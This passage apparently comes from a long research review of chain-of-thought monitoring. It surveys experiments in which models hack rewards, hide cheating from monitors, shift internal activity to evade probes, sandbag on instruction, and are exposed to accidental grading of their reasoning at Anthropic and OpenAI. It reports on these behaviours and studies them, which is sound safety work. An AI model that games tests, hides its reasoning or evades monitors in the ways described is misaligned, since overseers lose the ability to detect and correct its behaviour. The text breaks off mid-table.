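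A model could also earn the credit by copying its output into its reasoning. In Lean, 53% of the chains of thought contained the complete output, compared with none under the corrected reward. The researchers think the model was writing drafts there, partly because it sometimes revised the drafts. When they deleted the copied passages, the monitor's accuracy changed by at most 1.5 percentage points in any task.

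They then told a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, that the evaluator would reward reasoning that made its answer predictable. The share of chains of thought containing the answer at least twice rose from 4% to 55%, but the estimated mutual information rose only from 0.051 to 0.064. A judge found explicit attempts to game the reward in about 1% of cases. Repeating the answer has a limited effect because the estimate compares an output with other attempts at the same prompt, and if they all reach the same answer, repeating it doesn't distinguish them.

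Another weakness of the reward is that it measures how well the model can predict its output from its reasoning, which people may not be able to read. In a separate test, the researchers rewarded a small model for both solving equations and making the monitor expect a wrong answer. In one of five runs with the information reward, the model ended up writing text that the monitor could not follow but that still predicted the model's output, and it became very bad at solving the equations. In another run, the model stopped misleading the monitor and wrote out nearly every step.

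### When developers penalise only the answer

OpenAI's advice allows developers to penalise a model's output as long as they leave its reasoning alone. Drori, Marks and colleagues (2026), in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, found that such a penalty can still change the reasoning. They call this feedback spillover and trace it to two mechanisms.

One effect is parametric spillover, in which a penalty on the output changes parameters that the network also uses to write its reasoning. Korbak and colleagues had warned about this.

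The other mechanism, conditional spillover, arises because the model writes its reasoning first, and that reasoning influences its output. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gets 1 point for solving a task but loses 1 if its output mentions reading a secret file. Its output mentions the file 80% of the time when its reasoning does, and 10% of the time otherwise. If the model always solves the task, it averages 0.2 points when its reasoning mentions the file and 0.9 when it doesn't. Training therefore favours reasoning that doesn't mention the file, even though nobody checks the reasoning.

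Both mechanisms appear in the update that training makes to the network. Let $z$ be the reasoning, $o$ the output, $T$ the task reward and $P$ the penalty on the output. In its simplest form the update is

$$(T-P)\,\nabla\log\pi(z\mid x) \;+\; (T-P)\,\nabla\log\pi(o\mid x,z)$$

Here $\nabla\log\pi(z\mid x)$ is the change to the parameters that makes the reasoning more probable, and $\nabla\log\pi(o\mid x,z)$ does the same for the output. The penalty multiplies both, so a clean output makes whatever reasoning came before it more probable.

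A remedy called reward targeting removes $P$ from the part that trains the reasoning:

$$T\,\nabla\log\pi(z\mid x) \;+\; (T-P)\,\nabla\log\pi(o\mid x,z)$$

This stops conditional spillover, but training the output still changes parameters that the reasoning uses. The other remedy, called mind and face, uses separate models to write the reasoning and the output. Alone, it does not stop conditional spillover, because the model that writes the reasoning still gets a higher reward when it leads the other model to a clean output. The researchers therefore tested the remedies separately and together on three tasks, averaging ten runs for each result.

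In the first task, Qwen3-8B submitted answers to a puzzle to a checking program. The researchers had randomised the correct answers, so the model could succeed reliably only by reading the answer in the program's code. They penalised outputs that used the word "verifier" or, in other runs, used a language model to penalise any mention of reading the code. Under either penalty, the model nearly always submitted the right answer but mentioned reading the code less often in its reasoning. The two remedies together removed this effect and kept the training reward high.

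In the second task, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters had to find the derivative of a polynomial and factor it. The model was penalized for writing the fully expanded derivative in its output, and the expanded derivative then disappeared from its reasoning too. Using the remedies together brought most of it back, at the same training reward.

In the third task, the researchers again randomised the correct answers and gave Qwen3-4B a hint revealing each one. The penalty applied when the output mentioned the hint. The model kept using the hint but mentioned it much less in its reasoning. Each remedy, used alone, kept the hint visible to the monitor but reduced the training reward. With both remedies, the monitor did about as well as it had without the penalty, but the training reward fell almost to zero.

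According to the paper's abstract, the remedies improve on regular training in both monitorability and task performance. This fairly describes two of the three tasks. In the question task, developers would have had to choose between a model whose reasoning showed the hint and one that still earned much reward.

A reader of the researchers' summary objected that the polynomial task does not show concealment. The supposed bad behaviour was writing the expanded derivative. If the model no longer writes it anywhere, it has stopped the behaviour the penalty was meant to discourage rather than hidden it. The question task is different, because a model that earns a high reward must still be using the hint.

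The researchers agreed that the polynomial result was a large change in the kind of reasoning the model used, and said they had clarified this in the conference version. They also acknowledged that the word "obfuscate" in the title could mislead. The polynomial task is still good evidence for spillover, since a penalty on the output changed the reasoning, but only the other two tasks provide evidence of hidden behaviour.

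Some of the same researchers had reported early results in *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)* (lukemarks, jacob_drori and colleagues, July 2025). They penalised a model for using the word "detector" in its explanation of a puzzle, and in some runs the word disappeared from its reasoning. In another experiment, the model told the user that it could not read the checking program, even though it read the program in the same turn.

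Rohin Shah, who led the work on goal misgeneralisation, cautioned that the hack probably needed little or no reasoning, and that with only one task the model could learn narrow habits suited to that task. Shah also asked whether the researchers had needed to try many set-ups, which would have been good news for monitoring. They replied that the word penalties were the first thing they tried, though they went through a few versions of the language-model judge. The later paper answers the concern about a single task, but its hacks are also simple enough for a model to carry out without describing them.

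### Whether hiding carries over to new tasks

Skaf and colleagues showed that a model's use of substitutes extends to new names, but left open whether a model that learns to hide one kind of hack will also hide others. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues (2026) tested this with Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters.

They used four sets of multiple-choice questions, each with extra information that pointed to a rewarded answer. In the first, the prompt leaked marks for each option that favoured a wrong answer. In the second, the user stated a belief, and agreeing with it earned the reward. The third rewarded code that passed only a leaked set of tests, and the fourth rewarded a morally corrupt choice that benefited the user. The instructions always told the model to ignore the extra information.

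A language model penalised any text that revealed the hack. In some runs it read the chain of thought, and in others only the summary that the trained model wrote afterwards for the user. The researchers trained on three of the four sets and tested on the fourth, leaving out a different set each time. They also tested the models on medical questions in which the user held a dangerous false belief, a subject that never came up in training.

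When the penalty applied to the chain of thought, models kept hacking on unseen tasks while the monitor flagged almost none of their reasoning. The same happened when the penalty applied only to the summary. In one medical example, a model whose reasoning had never been penalised acted as if it were unsure about basic first aid for burns, then agreed with the user that essential oils were the right treatment. Other chains of thought went off topic, or looked normal but never mentioned the information that had determined the answer.

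The graphs for these results show the clearest examples from four training runs, so they demonstrate that hiding can transfer but not how reliably it does. The reward in both conditions also included a term for the length of the chain of thought, so the reasoning was under some pressure even in the summary runs. The penalty on summaries was stricter than the penalty on reasoning, so the experiment can't show which would cause more hiding if both were equally strict.

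In training, the extra information always appeared between special tags, so a model might have learned to leave out anything inside those tags without learning anything more general about hacks. To check, the researchers wrote the information into the questions as ordinary prose and tested the 8-billion-parameter models that had been under CoT pressure. Hiding still transferred when the unseen task involved leaked marks or code, though less strongly than before. It did not transfer to the task about agreeing with the user, and the result for the moral choices also departed from the pattern.

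The tags probably explain part of the transfer but not all of it, given the success on two of the four tasks. The models also didn't need to write anything down to pick the rewarded answer, so we can learn little from these results about hacks that require a written plan.

### What the older cases led people to expect

The multiplication task is a better example of displacement than almost any older case in the catalogue. Skaf and colleagues blocked one way of writing an operation and the model switched to a close equivalent, three times in a row, as Arbital's argument about the nearest unblocked strategy predicts. Hacks hidden from a monitor that reads the reasoning fit the same pattern, since the model keeps the rewarded action and changes the reasoning that the monitor penalises. The agent in Road Runner similarly found ways of dying that the Blocker did not detect.

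Displacement does not explain why reasoning changes when the penalty applies only to the output. The model has no penalty to avoid in its reasoning, so it could get the same reward by planning the hack openly and then writing a clean summary. Drori and colleagues' explanation requires that a single network write both the reasoning and the output, and that the output depend on the reasoning before it. The older agents had neither feature. Korbak and colleagues based their warning on how language models work, and nothing in the boat race or the block-stacking task would have suggested it.

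The results with the flawed reward alone need another explanation, because those runs had no penalty that could spill over. If any negative number earns the reward, the answer no longer has to follow from the working. The model can keep writing ordinary mathematics and end with a negative number, and nothing in training pushes the answer to match the working again.

The Salesforce model trained only on ROUGE produced high-scoring gibberish because the score did not measure readability. The parallel is loose, but a reward that measures only the answer likewise does nothing to keep the reasoning informative. In the mathematics task, correcting the checker alone reduced hacking to 2.6%, without any reward for the reasoning.

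## What makes a model hide its cheating or give it up

Penalising visible cheating sometimes teaches a model to hide it and sometimes to give it up. Anwar and colleagues saw both outcomes in runs that differed only in their random starting conditions. Other experiments suggest that the outcome depends on whether the monitor's mistakes follow a pattern, whether the model can easily find a cheat that fits that pattern, how strong the training pressure is, and whether the cheat needs written reasoning.

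### Random mistakes and predictable ones

Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in three environments that each contained a loophole.

| Environment | Task | Reward | Hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Solve medium and hard programming problems | 3 points for passing the tests, 0.5 for code that compiles | Redefine the function that runs the tests |
| Medical chat | Answer a patient who suggests a diagnosis | 1 point for matching a physician's answer, 0.5 for agreeing with a mistaken patient | Agree with the patient |
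| Biography | Write a paragraph about a historical figure | Number of facts, share of them that are true, and quality | Invent facts |

In several earlier experiments, the model was told about the hack or trained on examples first, but here it found each loophole by itself. The researchers ran every experiment ten times, with the training problems in a different order each time. The model wrote no chain of thought, so the monitors judged its answers or its internal activity. The results therefore concern monitors as proxies, and can't show how a model would change its written reasoning under the same pressure.

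Most of the comparisons used the coding environment. One monitor was Qwen3 235B, a much larger model, which judged each answer using a general description of reward hacking. The other was a probe of the model's internal activity, trained on different data. A flag from the monitor reduced the model's reward, but most runs still ended in hacking with either monitor.

For comparison, the researchers simulated monitors with 90% and 70% accuracy by randomly flipping the true label in 10% or 30% of cases. These monitors suppressed hacking at least as well as the judge and the probe, even where the judge or probe had been just as accurate before training.

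As in the earlier worked example, a model gains nothing by disguising a hack from a monitor with random errors, so it can only choose between hacking and honest work. Wong and colleagues estimate that under the 90% monitor a hack was worth 0.8 and an honest attempt about 1.25. A penalty of 3 points, equal to the reward for passing, reproduces both figures:

| | Before the penalty | Average penalty | Expected reward |
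|---|---|---|---|
| Hack | 3 + 0.5 = 3.5 | 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 | 0.8 |
| Honest attempt | 0.35 × 3 + 0.5 = 1.55 | 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 | 1.25 |

The 35% is roughly how often the model solved a problem honestly at the point where hacking usually broke out.

The same sum shows how accurate a monitor with random errors has to be. If the model solves a share $s$ of the problems and the monitor's accuracy is $a$, an honest attempt is worth more than a hack when

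$$3s + 0.5 - 3(1-a) > 3.5 - 3a, \quad \text{that is, when } a > 1 - \frac{s}{2}$$

With $s$ at 35%, the monitor needs an accuracy above 82.5% to make honesty the better choice. At 70% accuracy, a hack is still worth 1.40 and an honest attempt only 0.65. The monitor does narrow this gap, which should slow the spread of hacking. The 70% monitor could still match the judge and the probe because most of their runs hacked too.

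A model can still cheat and sometimes escape detection when a check's errors are random, as Ofria's digital organisms did after he randomised the test inputs. The robot hand could fool its raters more easily because they misjudged depth the same way every time.

The researchers used the true labels to simulate monitors with random errors. Developers can't do the same in real training, because if they had those labels, they would not need a monitor. The simulated monitors are still useful as a benchmark, since they show how much of a real monitor's failure comes from the pattern in its mistakes.

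### How the model got past the judge and the probe

The model's hacks came with more explanation when the judge was monitoring it. A block of explanation followed the code in 5% of hacks without the judge and 29% with it. Printed test cases with labels rose from 5% to 21%, and a few programs just printed "All tests passed!" Wong and colleagues conclude that basic tricks can fool judges, but they have only weak evidence that these features caused the judge to miss hacks. Comments in the code had the strongest correlation with the judge's accuracy, at −0.12, and they did not become more common under the judge.

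Learning to get past one judge also helped the model get past others. In three of the runs, the accuracy of the training judge, Qwen3 235B, fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. A second judge would therefore add less protection than if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's.

The four judges had performed about equally well on a fixed test before training. During training, the more capable ones tended to stay more accurate. Models trained against the strongest judge, GLM 5.1, solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained against Qwen3 235B. Letting the judges reason before giving a verdict made Qwen3 235B more accurate at the end of training but made GLM 5.1 less accurate, possibly because GLM 5.1 became more likely to accept comments that justified overwriting the tests.

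The model got past the probe in two stages. It first wrote the kinds of hacks that the probe had missed from the start. Later its internal activity shifted, so the probe gave a hack a lower score than it would have given the same text in the original model. Hacking was already common before this shift, so the model had not needed the shift to begin cheating.

A model can also learn to evade a monitor without learning to hack. The researchers trained another probe on hacks from three earlier runs in the same environment. When they repeated those runs with the new probe, the model did not start hacking and its internal activity did not shift. In seven new runs, the probe still suppressed hacking, but the activity shifted about as much as with the ordinary probe. Developers who checked only for hacking would have called these seven runs a success, even though training had made the probe less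 reliable.

### How hard to push

To measure how much a monitor contributed to training, Wong and colleagues compared the size of its penalty with the rest of the reward:

$$D = \text{average of } \frac{|r_{\text{monitor}}|}{|r_{\text{format}}| + |r_{\text{correct}}|}$$

They averaged over the first 20 training steps, before hacking emerged. They varied $D$ by changing the penalty's size, the threshold for a flag and how the penalty worked.

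Runs with a higher $D$ hacked less (correlation −0.65). Among the probe runs, a higher $D$ also went with more of the internal shift, but more weakly (0.24). Pushing harder therefore reduced hacking and, to a lesser extent, taught evasion.

The model learned the hack despite light, infrequent penalties, without first learning to evade the monitor. When the penalty was very heavy, growing in proportion to the probe's score and with double weight, 40% of runs ended with the model giving only wrong answers. In those runs it no longer gamed the tests and gamed only the monitor, by shifting its internal activity to lower the probe's score.

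A gentler option is screening, in which developers drop flagged attempts from training instead of penalising them. With the probe, this stopped the internal shift completely, but the model could still learn hacks that the probe missed. With the judges, screening brought no benefit. Unlike the rejection sampling that OpenAI tested, screening lets the model keep learning from accepted attempts, so missed hacks still earn reward and become more common.

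Gao and colleagues had found a similar limit with learned rewards. OpenAI's penalised model began to hide its hacks after about a quarter of its training. The flaws in a monitor or reward model determine how much optimisation it can withstand.

### Giving the model problems it can solve

Wong and colleagues also varied the difficulty of the problems. Before training, the model could solve 20% of the hard set, 38% of the medium set and 49% of the easy set. Without a monitor, every run on the hard set ended in hacking, but only 60% of runs on the easy set did. Each group had only about ten runs, so chance could explain part of that difference, but it is unlikely to explain why hacking also began about 70 steps later on the easy set. Doubling the length of the easy runs to 800 steps made little difference, so the easier problems seem to have prevented hacking in some runs rather than just delaying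 it.

The reward alone doesn't explain this. Without a monitor, a hack always passed and honest work sometimes failed, even on the easy set. A likelier explanation is how the algorithm compares attempts at the same problem. If a share $p$ of the attempts earn the full reward and the others earn the same lower amount, each successful attempt gets an advantage of

$$\frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

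This is about 2.0 when $p$ is 20% and 1.0 when it is 49%. If hacks are rare, one on the easy set therefore gets about half as much reinforcement as one on the hard set, because more honest solutions are rewarded alongside it. On a problem that no honest attempt solves, a single hack among 16 attempts gets 3.9. Problems vary a lot around these averages, but the direction of the difference fits the result.

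A monitor can also be less accurate when the problems are easier. By the earlier formula, a monitor with random errors would need 90% accuracy to favour honest work when the model solves 20% of the problems, and about 76% when it solves 49%.

In medical chat, the model learned to agree with mistaken patients, even though this earned only half as much reward as a correct diagnosis. Agreeing with someone is much easier for a small model than learning medicine. The robot hand's illusion was probably also easier than a real grasp. A model can therefore learn an easy exploit even when an honest strategy would earn more reward.

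### What better design achieved

The researchers then applied these lessons to the medical and biography environments. They lowered the monitor's threshold to catch more hacks, replaced hard problems with easier ones, and either used a stronger judge or combined the probe with screening. The table compares hacking rates with those of a model with no monitor.

| Environment and monitor | Simple version | Improved version |
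|---|---|---|
| Medical chat, probe | No reduction | 22.4 points lower |
| Medical chat, judge | Some reduction | 23.2 points lower |
| Biography, probe | No reduction | 9 points lower |
| Biography, judge | No reduction | 86.2 points lower |

In medical chat, the improved monitors reduced hacking to the level of a model trained without the loophole. The probe lowered performance there by 1.2 points, while the judge did not lower it at all. In the biography task, the lower threshold and the stronger judge accounted for most of the improvement.

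The probe did badly on biographies because it was trained on examples unlike the hacks that emerged during reinforcement learning. It detected 68% of the invented facts in its training data but only about 30% of those hacks. Easier problems and screening slightly worsened its results, so these remedies don't work in every setting.

All the experiments used one small model and loopholes the researchers knew about. A lower threshold is also easier to recommend when researchers can check how much honest work it flags. Wong and colleagues say that monitoring does not replace careful environment design.

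### When the monitor goes quiet

In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhou and Tao (2026) tested whether developers could judge a penalty by the monitor's own output. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on short Python exercises and rewarded it for passing one visible test. The model could cheat by writing code that returned the expected value for that test alone. The researchers detected cheating with two further tests per exercise that did not affect the reward.

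This model did write a chain of thought. The monitor measured how early in its reasoning the model settled on its final program. The researchers cut the reasoning off a quarter of the way through, made the model answer, and checked whether the program matched the one it had eventually given. An early match was suspicious because a model can copy the expected value immediately, while a real solution usually takes more reasoning. A second version cut the reasoning at five points. In both versions, an attempt lost reward if the model settled on its program earlier than in the average attempt at the same exercise.

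By the end of training, the median score was zero in every run with either version. The share of outputs that passed the visible test but failed a further one varied enormously:

| Monitor | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cut point | 93.0% | 13.3% | 9.4% |
| Five cut points | 15.6% | 93.8% | 88.3% |
| Probe | 95.3% | 96.9% | 96.1% |

The runs in each row differed only in their random seed. Without a monitor, the figure was 98.4%. The average scores were no more helpful than the medians. With one cut point, the run with the most cheating had the lowest average, 0.02, while the other two averaged 0.13 and 0.15.

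The cheating models had learned to begin their chains of thought with filler. In one run, all 128 sampled chains opened with the same sentence about reading the test cases carefully, and nearly all the cheating programs copied the visible test's value. The penalty encouraged filler because it took reward only from attempts that settled on an answer earlier than their group's average, so no attempt lost reward if the whole group put off the answer.

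The probe in the table failed for a simpler reason. The researchers had validated it at the end of the model's code, but during training the software appended a question and answer and read the probe after them. The score at that position was practically zero from the first recorded step. A developer who looked only at the score would have seen a perfect result, even though the probe wasn't working.

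As in OpenAI's experiment, few flags need not mean little cheating. Suppose a model cheats in a share $h$ of its outputs, and the monitor catches a share $c$ of the cheating and wrongly flags a share $e$ of honest work. The total share flagged is

$$f = hc + (1-h)e$$

If $e$ is zero and the monitor catches one cheat in a hundred, it flags 0.94% of the outputs of a model that cheats 94% of the time. It flags almost the same share, 0.9%, if the model cheats 9% of the time and the monitor catches one cheat in ten. Developers therefore can't work out the cheating rate $h$ from the flag rate $f$ unless they know the catch rate $c$, which training may have changed. They need a separate check of behaviour that does not affect the reward, such as Zhou and Tao's further tests.

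Zhou and Tao did three training runs with each monitor, which is enough to show that both outcomes occur but not how often. They stopped after 120 training steps, so the models that cheated less might have cheated more with further training. They also used a very weak penalty for drifting from the starting model. They cite an earlier study by Taufeeque and colleagues in which honest behaviour appeared when both that penalty and the monitor's were strong enough. The strength of the penalties may therefore matter as much as the choice of monitor.

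### Cheats that need written reasoning

All the hacks so far in this comparison were short, and the model could carry them out without describing them. In a 2025 Google DeepMind paper, Emmons and colleagues tested whether models could hide reasoning they needed. METR later repeated one of the experiments with other models.

In METR's test, the model had to answer a hard science question while making its reasoning appear to belong to a different science. METR used 152 questions on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet did much better with a chain of thought than without one. Claude 4 Sonnet, for example, had to explain how Maxwell's equations would change if isolated magnetic poles existed, and wrote its answer as a chemistry lab procedure. A second model judged whether the text contained reasoning from the real subject.

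In the original experiment, two Gemini models could not get past the monitor without losing a lot of accuracy. METR found the same with two Claude models and GPT-4o. Given one disguised solution and one ordinary one, even GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, rated the disguised one as more suspicious about 82% of the time, and o3 did so about 94% of the time. When METR turned on the Claude models' separate reasoning mode, the monitor caught nearly every attempt, because the models began by writing out their plan to disguise the reasoning.

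These models had only instructions and no practice at fooling the monitor. METR warns that a model might be better at this if its developers had trained its reasoning against a monitor. Skaf and colleagues' coin task supports this, although their model learned to encode only which side of a coin faced up.

Emmons and colleagues argued that a chain of thought becomes monitorable when the model needs it. Bürger and colleagues consider this claim too coarse and distinguish four levels of need. The examples in this table apply those four levels to coding hacks.

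| Level | What requires the written reasoning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing | A hack on an easy exercise, which the model could write at once |
| 1 | The answer, but not necessarily the behaviour of interest | A hard problem that the model analyses before it hard-codes the result |
| 2 | The behaviour, which may be spread thinly through other reasoning | A leaning towards shortcuts that slightly affects every step of an analysis |
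| 3 | A run of consecutive steps mainly about the behaviour | Working out how an unfamiliar grading program stores its answers |

Bürger and colleagues tested four Qwen and Gemma models and found monitoring failures at levels 0, 1 and 2. The medical diagnoses described earlier, in which models did not mention the influence of the patient's sex, are failures at level 1. Bürger and colleagues think Emmons and colleagues very probably tested level 3, where they expect monitoring to work if the run of steps is long enough.

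Deleting a check from a test, as OpenAI's penalised model did, is probably a level 0 or level 1 hack. Even at level 3, needing many steps does not guarantee that the model will describe them in its text, because it might write unrelated words while it works something out internally.

### How well models control what they write

A model needs some control over its chain of thought to disguise its reasoning deliberately. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced CoT-Control, a test of this ability. It pairs more than 13,000 problems with instructions about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or leaving out a word that the problem makes hard to avoid. The score is the share of chains of thought that comply.

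OpenAI tested how well 13 models follow instructions about their reasoning and reported scores from 0.1% to 15.4% for current frontier models. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports a higher score, 36.1%, for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It also reports that the models followed instructions about their final answers more often, scoring between 37.8% and 69.3%. When told to avoid the word "XOR", GPT-5.2 used it several times, remarked on the mistake and then used it four more times.

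Larger open models had somewhat more control over their chains of thought, but longer reasoning reduced it. Reinforcement learning cut one Olmo model's controllability score more than tenfold. Telling models that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised scores by at most four points. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reported that the model controlled only 0.3% of chains of thought that were 10,000 characters long, compared with 0.2% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at that time and planned to track it in later models.

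Six months later the scores were very different. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes the company's own results for chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, along with results from AISI:

| Test | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, CoT-Control | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| AISI, controllability | Not given | 48% | 93% |

Shorter reasoning is easier to control, so these figures are not directly comparable with the 0.3% for GPT-5.4 on longer chains. But OpenAI's comparison of the three models uses similar lengths, and Astra's advantage appeared across all eight types of instruction.

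Astra's control increased during reinforcement learning, whereas the Olmo model's had fallen. OpenAI does not know what caused the increase, but it is fairly confident that significant direct grading of the chain of thought was not responsible. The increase coincided with a growing ability to do tasks without written reasoning, but this correlation doesn't show that one caused the other.

Following a formatting instruction is very different from hiding a cheat, so OpenAI also tested evasion directly. It instructed Astra to attack a honeypot and had a monitor read only the chain of thought. The monitor caught every successful attack when the prompt did not mention monitoring. When OpenAI told Astra about the monitor, without asking it to hide anything, Astra wrote much less reasoning and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks. Astra carried out some successful attacks without writing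 any reasoning. A monitor that also saw the actions still caught all of them.

Astra differed most clearly from Sol when OpenAI told the models to answer questions wrongly on purpose and avoid detection. A monitor that read the models' reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. Monitoring the whole exchange did not reliably help here, since a deliberate wrong answer can look just like an honest mistake. These tests measured what Astra could do when instructed, so they don't show how often it would hide errors without being told to.

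Astra did much worse when the hidden task needed reasoning. OpenAI asked it to secretly solve a difficult mathematics problem during a software task and hide the numerical answer in its code. The problems normally took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. Astra could solve some of them alongside the software task, but a monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions always detected the extra work. The monitor was told to look for irrelevant mathematics, which made detection easier than it would be for an unknown kind of cheating. Sol often failed problems that it could solve as its main task.

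From results like these, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) infers that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. More tasks now fall into that group. AISI estimated that, without a chain of thought, Sol could solve half of the competition mathematics problems that take humans 3.6 minutes, and Astra could solve half of those that take 30.9 minutes. AISI warned that Astra's figure could be too high if the model had seen some of the problems in training. Astra might therefore be able to cheat without a written plan in some cases where Sol would need one.

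## Evidence from the training of commercial models

In 2025 OpenAI warned that grading a model's reasoning could teach it to hide its cheating. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have since found that they had accidentally included the reasoning in what some programs scored when grading their commercial models. These accidents are a rough test of the warning on much larger models than most researchers can train, but the companies rarely have an otherwise identical model with ungraded reasoning for comparison.

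### Anthropic's disclosures

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April alongside Claude Mythos Preview, disclosed that a technical error had given the code that calculates rewards access to the model's chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, or training attempts. These episodes came from three areas: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

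A program that only compares the final answer with a known solution gives the same reward whatever the reasoning contains, even if it has access to that reasoning. But in some of these episodes the reasoning went to preference models, neural networks trained to score responses roughly as people would, and these may well give lower scores for some kinds of reasoning. Anthropic did not publish a breakdown by scoring method, so 8% is best read as an upper limit on how often this error let the reasoning change the reward.

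Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes two earlier incidents of this kind. In one, an error exposed the reasoning of Opus 4.6 in less than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. In the other, the reasoning of Claude Opus 4 was also exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not clearly decided whether it wanted to avoid this.

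Newer models had the problem too. According to a summary on the investment platform Webull, Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) estimated that reasoning had leaked into the reward in at least 2.7% of episodes for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company has added controls intended to bring this below 0.1%.

Redwood thinks that someone at Anthropic could have found the 8% error in a few hours by reading exactly what the reward code received in 100 random episodes. If a share $s$ of episodes is affected, the chance that such a sample includes at least one of them is

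$$1-(1-s)^{100}$$

| Share of episodes affected | Chance that 100 random checks include one |
|---|---|
| 8% (Mythos Preview) | Over 99.9% |
| 2.7% (Fable 5 and Mythos 5, lower bound) | 94% |
| 0.1% (Anthropic's new target) | 10% |
| 0.01% (earlier Opus 4.6 error, upper bound) | 1% |

Reading samples by hand would catch a large leak but usually miss a small one. For small leaks, Redwood suggests an automatic test that changes only the reasoning in a finished episode and checks whether the reward changes.

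Anthropic does not know how much the 8% error affected Mythos Preview's reasoning. It considers it plausible that the error had some effect on the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets, but its tests give mixed evidence. Paraphrasing the model's reasoning on mathematics problems did not hurt its answers, so the model was probably not using a private code there. On SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model must complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing, Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8% of transcripts with long reasoning, compared with about 0% for earlier models. A second test of the same kind showed little change from Opus.

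The rise on SHADE-Arena is hard to attribute to the error alone, because Opus 4.6 was trained with the same error. Redwood gives the 8% figure for all three models, although Anthropic reports it only for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview is also much more capable than Opus 4.6, which could explain the rise by itself.

### The incident at OpenAI

Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* gives a second-hand account of a similar incident at OpenAI. The reviewer read an early draft of the company's analysis and discussed it with OpenAI staff, who added some missing details in response.

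OpenAI built a system that automatically detects when training grades a model's reasoning. When the company ran the system on past training runs, it found that some graders had seen the chain of thought of several recent models. These graders were language models that scored transcripts, and their scores fed into the reward. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of trajectories (complete attempts at a task).

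OpenAI's training had put such pressure on its models' reasoning, although outsiders had until then thought the company was avoiding the problem. In its post about Anthropic, Redwood had praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding it, partly because OpenAI's models seemed quite willing to write about their intent to misbehave. Redwood's inference was reasonable given the visible reasoning.

OpenAI concluded that the grading was unlikely to have done much harm, for two main reasons. First, it compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that could not. The two kinds agreed about as often as two graders that could not see the reasoning and had slightly different instructions. Second, the models' scores on OpenAI's own monitorability tests stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, a smaller-scale case, and found no effect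 on the score, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

OpenAI also ran separate experiments in which it deliberately applied various amounts of pressure to reasoning. All but one of these experiments used more affected samples than any released model had received, and the properties OpenAI measured did not change. The reviewer found this evidence compelling for properties such as how confident the reasoning sounds, but thought other properties might change much faster.

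### How a faint pressure could escape measurement

The reviewer's main objection concerns statements that a model makes very rarely. Imagine that GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the graded trajectories, and that the grader lowered the reward only in those cases. The share of all trajectories affected would be

$$1.5\% \times 0.1\% = 0.015 \times 0.001 = 0.000015$$

or 15 in a million. (The review gives this product as 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, which is ten times too high.) Over the course of training, the model might learn to stop mentioning the goal without changing its reasoning in any other way.

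Neither of OpenAI's main checks would reliably detect this. The monitorability score might stay the same, because it measures other behaviour. The comparison of graders is too coarse. If two graders that cannot see the reasoning disagree 3% of the time because their instructions differ, nobody would notice a further disagreement in 0.1% of cases.

Fifteen in a million can still be many trajectories because commercial training runs are very large. The reviewer guesses that this one might have involved ten trillion tokens. On that guess, graders saw the reasoning in trajectories totalling 150 billion tokens, and 0.1% of that is 150 million. If a trajectory averages 5,000 tokens, the model would have lost reward for the statement about 30,000 times.

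To compare this with experiments, one needs to know how much of the reward depends on the reasoning. The reviewer uses a simple rule. If the reasoning moves the reward by $\sigma_{\text{CoT}}$, measured as a standard deviation, and the whole reward varies by $\sigma$, then training on $N$ trajectories changes the reasoning about as much as training on

$$N \times \frac{\sigma_{\text{CoT}}}{\sigma}$$

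trajectories in which the reasoning alone decided the reward. The reviewer suspects that even after scaling down in this way, OpenAI's run may have applied more pressure than almost any published experiment on the subject. The scaling used the product that was ten times too high, so the case for this is weaker than the review suggests. OpenAI knows the real size of the run but treats it as commercially sensitive.

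The rule is also only an approximation and could be wrong in either direction. In the simple model of training described earlier, training acts on a behaviour in proportion to how often it occurs. A statement that appears in 0.1% of attempts is therefore affected about a hundredth as strongly as one that appears in 10%, so rare statements are slow to disappear.

But the training algorithm can also magnify a small penalty. DeepSeek's method compares 16 attempts at the same problem and divides by the spread of their rewards. If 15 of them earn exactly the same reward and the last earns slightly less because of one sentence, its advantage is

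$$-\sqrt{15} \approx -3.9$$

however slight the difference. OpenAI has not published the details of its algorithm, so outsiders cannot tell which effect would matter more.

The reviewer judged that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the extra concern about deploying these models that the news of the grading would otherwise have caused. This is different from an 80% chance that the grading was harmless. The following invented numbers show how evidence can remove most of a concern and leave one part of it untouched:

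| Possible effect of the grading | Probability before the tests | Chance of a constant score if true | Probability after the tests |
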